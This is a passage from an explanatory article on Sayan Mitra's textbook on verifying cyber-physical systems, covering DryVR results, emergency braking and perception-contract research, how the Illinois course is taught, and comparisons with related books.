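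In practice the researchers used far fewer simulations. They learned discrepancy functions for dozens of control states and tested each on 1,000 new simulations. With more than 10 training simulations, the bound held at 96% of the test points, and with more than 20 it held at over 99.9%. This is good evidence that the bounds are usually right, but the exceptions could include the behavior that ends in a crash. A "safe" answer from DryVR is therefore a proof only if the learned bound is correct, while an "unsafe" answer is easier to trust because an engineer can rerun the simulation behind it.

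The paper reports eight verification runs on models of an engine, an automatic transmission and several driving maneuvers. DryVR found the system safe in five runs and unsafe in three, and each run took 21 to 217 seconds on a laptop. For example, it found the overtaking maneuver safe when the slower car started 14 to 16 units along the road, and unsafe when that car started at 4 to 6.5.

### How hard should the second car brake?

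Fan, Qi and Mitra applied DryVR to automatic emergency braking in 2017. In their scenario, two cars travel in the same lane at 30 metres per second. The front car brakes gently, and after a reaction time the rear car brakes somewhat harder. The researchers counted any gap of less than 2 metres as a collision.

They divided the initial gap, from 40 to 50 metres, into 10 intervals, and the reaction time, from 0.7 to 2.4 seconds, into 17. For each of the 170 combinations, DryVR either found that no collision was possible or calculated an upper bound on the collision speed. The highest bound was 17.5 metres per second, for a gap of 40 to 41 metres and a reaction time of 2.3 to 2.4 seconds. Each scenario took 3 to 5 seconds to analyze.

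Fan and colleagues then weighted each result by how likely that gap and reaction time were, and got an expected worst-case collision speed of 2.86 metres per second. They proposed this kind of figure as a measure of risk for the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262. The calculation assumes that gaps and reaction times are independent, but drivers who follow closely may, for instance, be more alert.

A third car made the safe region smaller. At 22 metres per second, with equal braking and reaction times of 1.8 to 1.9 seconds, two cars were safe with a gap of more than 44 metres. Three cars needed more than 47 metres between the first and second, and more than 49 between the second and third. Testing each pair of cars separately would not have revealed this. The cars were simulated with a demonstration model from the makers of Simulink, so the distances are not meant as guidance for real roads.

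*Verse* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DryVR's successor, a Python library of the same name. Engineers write each vehicle's decision rules as ordinary code, and Verse can use DryVR to calculate the reachable sets. It handles larger groups of vehicles, but its boxes give looser bounds as the group grows. In the 2026 comparison, Li and colleagues analyzed a line of braking vehicles whose true smallest gap is between 11.5 and 12.9 metres. Verse was 21 to 42 times faster than JuliaReach, but the gap it could guarantee fell from 11.13 metres with two vehicles to 7.70 with three and 4.26 with four. All three proofs succeeded because the required gap was at least 1 metre. If the guaranteed gap kept falling at that rate, the proof would fail with a fifth vehicle, even though the vehicles would still be more than 11 metres apart.

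## Who is the book for, how is it taught, and how has it been received?

Mitra told Roehrs that the book is for "graduate students and researchers" in areas such as robotics, autonomous systems and design automation, and that he hoped "motivated undergraduate students" could follow it too. Readers don't need much mathematics to start. The University of Illinois catalogue lists only a linear algebra course or its equivalent as a prerequisite for *ECE 584*, the course that developed alongside the book.

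The book fits a one-semester course, and Mitra left room for several tracks through it. Each chapter after the introduction ends with exercises, and there are also programming assignments. The book is not free, but its companion site has free editable slides, extra problems, and code for the demonstrations and assignments, all provided by Mitra.

### The course at Illinois

Huan Zhang taught ECE/CS 584 from the book in spring 2025, and Mitra taught it in the fall. Students do the assigned reading before class. The lectures give "a complementary view" of the reading rather than repeating it, according to Zhang's course page, the University of Illinois' *ECE/CS 584* (2025).

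The course readings take the book's chapters out of order. After the first fall lecture, Mitra (2025), in *Verifying learning-enabled cyberphysical systems*, assigned chapter 2 with the start of chapter 7 and its section on solvers, so students read about proofs of invariants before the chapter on differential equations.

The first automaton in that lecture has a single whole-number variable. Each step halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. Mitra states two requirements. The first is that a run from any start between 1 and 200 never goes above 10,000. A short program can prove this by trying all 200 starts, since every run ends up in the loop 4, 2, 1. The highest value is 9,232, which the run from 27 reaches. The second requirement is that a run from *any* positive start eventually reaches 1. No number of trial runs can prove that, and Mitra quotes the mathematician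 Paul Erdős's remark that mathematics was "not yet ready for such problems".

Both teachers assign homework that mixes pencil-and-paper proofs with some coding, mostly in the first two-thirds of the semester. The rest of the work is a research project, in which students build a verification system alone or in pairs. A good project takes six to eight hours a week. The teachers grade projects on soundness of claims, significance, presentation and effort, and they advise students to choose something risky. They say the projects often become publishable.

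| Share of the grade | Spring 2025 (Zhang) | Fall 2025 (Mitra) |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | 40% | 40% |
| Midterm exam | none | 15% |
| Research project | 55% | 40% |
| Participation | 5% | 5% |

The university does not seem to have offered the course in 2026. In late November its catalogue still showed fall 2025 as the course's most recent semester, and Mitra lists a different course, on safe autonomy, for spring 2026.

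A few other universities have used the book. The companion site's page of *Related Courses* names these:

- University of Konstanz, 2021, taught by Stefan Leue
- University of Illinois, fall 2021 (Mitra) and spring 2025 (Zhang)
- Indian Institute of Technology, Guwahati, 2021–22, taught by Purandar Bhaduri and S. Ramesh
- a course by Sathish Gopalakrishnan of the University of British Columbia, with no date

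Teachers have to email Mitra to be listed, so the list probably misses some courses. It leaves out at least two at Illinois, Mitra's in fall 2025 and Zhang's in spring 2024.

### What teachers have added

The book's contents list shows only one subsection on verifying machine-learning modules, a further-reading section on page 244. Instructors have since given the subject much more attention. Zhang added material on it in spring 2024, according to the University of Illinois' *ECE/CS 584* (2024), and both 2025 courses did the same. For the fall, the University of Illinois' *ECE/CS 584* (2025) announced "new topics and examples on AI-enabled systems".

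One reason for the change appears in Mitra's opening lecture, which describes how an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The car's perception system had detected her six seconds earlier, but it kept switching between labels such as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", and the car never braked. Uber had also disabled the automatic emergency braking to avoid jerky rides, and the backup driver was looking at her phone.

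The methods in the earlier chapters need a model of every part of the system, and a camera with a neural network behind it is very hard to model. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) name two barriers in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*. A proof has to cover how the scene turns into an image, which depends on light and weather in complicated ways, and neural networks have no meaningful specification. For example, nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

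Mitra's group has tried to get round the missing specification with *perception contracts*. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a contract as a rule that assigns a set of readings to each true state of the car. It must meet two conditions:

- In any weather that the contract covers, every reading the perception module produces in that state belongs to the set.
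- Whichever reading in the set the controller receives, its next action keeps the car inside a chosen set of safe states.

With such a contract, safety can be proved without analyzing the inside of the neural network. The group had earlier used contracts this way to verify a lane-keeping system. On the road, the car has only the reading, not its true state, so Miao and colleagues use the contract to work out which true states could have produced the reading. Suppose that when the car ahead is d metres away, the reading always lies between d − 2 and d + 3. A reading of 23 metres then means the true gap is between 20 and 25. The correction gives the controller the riskiest of these values, 20.

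They prove that the corrected car stays safe under three assumptions. The range of possible states must always contain the true one, the controller must be safe when perception is perfect, and actions that are safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky state. The last assumption is reasonable for following distance, because braking hard enough for a 20-metre gap is also enough for 25 metres, but it is doubtful for steering. A sharp right turn may save a car at the left edge of its lane, but it would take a car near the right edge out of the lane, even if that car was slightly closer to the centre.

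Miao and colleagues tested the correction in a driving simulator, with one standard neural network to find the car ahead and another to find the lane. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but in only nine with the neural networks, all in clear weather. In the other 45, it hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those safe, and these drives took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

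The remaining 12 drives failed because the true state fell outside the calculated range. The researchers had learned the ranges from about 5,000 pairs of readings and true states, and in tests on new data the true state fell outside the range about one time in eleven. As with DryVR's learned bounds, the theorem is sound, but nobody can guarantee that its main assumption holds. The failures also depended heavily on the controller, with nine of the 12 occurring under one steering method and none under another, in the same weather and with the same neural networks.

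Other work deals with the images themselves. A neural network verifier such as CROWN, one of the tools in Mitra's course, can bound a network's output when each pixel may vary within some range, but somebody has to supply realistic ranges. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which Zhang and Mitra co-wrote, calculates them for a moving camera. The program works on scenes made of up to about 750,000 colored, partly transparent blobs, which software can learn from photographs. For each pixel, it finds a lower and an upper limit on the color that any camera position in a given region could produce, such as all positions within a 10-centimetre sideways shift.

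The limits are an over-approximation, so they can cause false alarms. If the movement leaves it unclear which of several blobs is in front, a simple calculation may treat them all as frontmost, which turns the upper limit white even though no real image would be white. The program reduces this effect by checking, for each pair of blobs, whether one can hide the other. Its guarantee applies only to the reconstructed scene, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who was not in the photographs.

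### Endorsements and reviews

The book's companion site has three endorsements. Richard Murray of Caltech praises the book's "thoroughly modern view" of the subject. Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania calls it "an excellent textbook" and recommends it for graduate students. Sanjoy Baruah of Washington University in St. Louis finds it rigorous but comprehensible, and says it also suits readers who want to look up a single topic.

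These endorsements are publicity, and two of the three writers have some connection to the book's contents. Murray wrote *Verifying Cyber-Physical Interactions in Safety-Critical Systems*, the 2013 article about Alice, with Mitra and Wongpiromsarn. Alur co-invented the region method that chapter 9 covers. He also wrote a competing textbook, which makes his praise more generous, though he has called another competing book an "excellent textbook" too.

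There seems to be no independent review of the book. Formal Methods Europe, an association for researchers in mathematical verification, has a committee that reviews books in the field. Its *Book Reviews* lists ten reviews between October 2020 and October 2024, but none of Mitra's book. The committee reviews only two or three books a year and must pass over many good ones, so the omission is weak evidence about the book's quality.

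Other people teach from the book or send students to it, which is the best outside evidence of how it has been received. *Literature*, a reading list for a course on hybrid systems, recommends it as a general reference on verification and points students to the free slides and code. In his opening lecture, Mitra mentions that alumni of the Illinois course have become professors at MIT, Vanderbilt and elsewhere, but this is weaker evidence because several of them were his own doctoral students and graduated before the book came out.

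### Other books on the subject

Alur's *Principles of Cyber-Physical Systems* is the closest alternative. According to Fahrenberg in *Rajeev Alur*, it centers on compositional modeling, the construction of large models from smaller ones. Mitra's book has one chapter on that subject. Alur also devotes a chapter to real-time scheduling, which is choosing the order in which a processor runs its tasks so that each finishes by its deadline. Mitra's contents list has no such chapter, but it includes one on data-driven verification, which has no counterpart in Fahrenberg's account of Alur's book. The two books share a good deal, including barrier certificates, temporal logic, thermostats and balls that bounce infinitely often.

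Fahrenberg recommends Alur's book for advanced undergraduates and graduate students, and for self-study. It requires only the mathematical maturity of someone a few years into a degree. Alur's book is probably the safer starting point for an undergraduate, since Mitra only hoped that undergraduates would be able to follow his.

André Platzer's *Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), written for undergraduates, is about twice as long as Mitra's book. Platzer describes systems with small programs that contain differential equations, rather than with automata as Mitra does, and uses a logic with rules for proving statements about these programs. In their review *André Platzer*, Knapp and Roggenbach (2020) contrast this approach with model checking, the automatic exploration of a system's states, on which earlier textbooks had concentrated. Undecidability limits model checking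 for hybrid systems, as the two-counter machine in chapter 9 of Mitra's book illustrates.

The review opens with a puzzle from 1991 that illustrates the difference. A mouse runs towards a hole in the wall, and after a delay a cat sets off from the same place, each at a constant speed. If the hole is 6 metres away and the mouse runs at 2 metres per second and the cat at 6, the mouse needs three seconds and the cat one, so the cat must start less than two seconds late to catch the mouse. A reachability tool could check those numbers, or a limited range around them. A proof in logic can keep the distance X, the mouse's speed V, the cat's speed W and the delay D as symbols, and establish that the cat catches the mouse exactly when D + X/W is less than X/V. The proof covers all distances, speeds and delays, but a person may have to guide it.

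Mitra's book covers both approaches in about half the space. Knapp and Roggenbach find Platzer's book excellent on symbolic reasoning, though somewhat repetitive for experienced readers. They also note that it rarely discusses alternative methods or open research questions. Mitra's book is a better choice for someone who wants to survey the methods before choosing one.

Chuchu Fan's *Formal Methods for Safe Autonomy* (2024) is more a follow-up to Mitra's textbook than a competitor. Fan was Mitra's doctoral student, took the Illinois course, and now teaches at MIT. The 184-page book grew out of her dissertation, which won the ACM Doctoral Dissertation Award for 2020, and focuses on the data-driven methods that Mitra covers in his last chapter. Dang (2025), in *Book Review*, describes it as having four chapters of background followed by four of new results, including discrepancy functions and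 DryVR.

One of the other new chapters is about systems whose parts act in an unpredictable order. Ten actions can occur in 3,628,800 orders, and older methods could skip an order only if swapping two actions made no difference. Fan's version also allows swaps that make a small difference, which greatly reduces the number of cases and still gives a useful guarantee. Another new chapter is about synthesis, which gets only a few pages in Mitra's contents list. In synthesis, a computer designs a controller that meets the requirement instead of checking one that an engineer has written. Dang thinks the book can introduce graduate students to the field, but warns that a deep understanding takes a background in logic, dynamical systems, model checking and controller synthesis, much of which Mitra's book covers.
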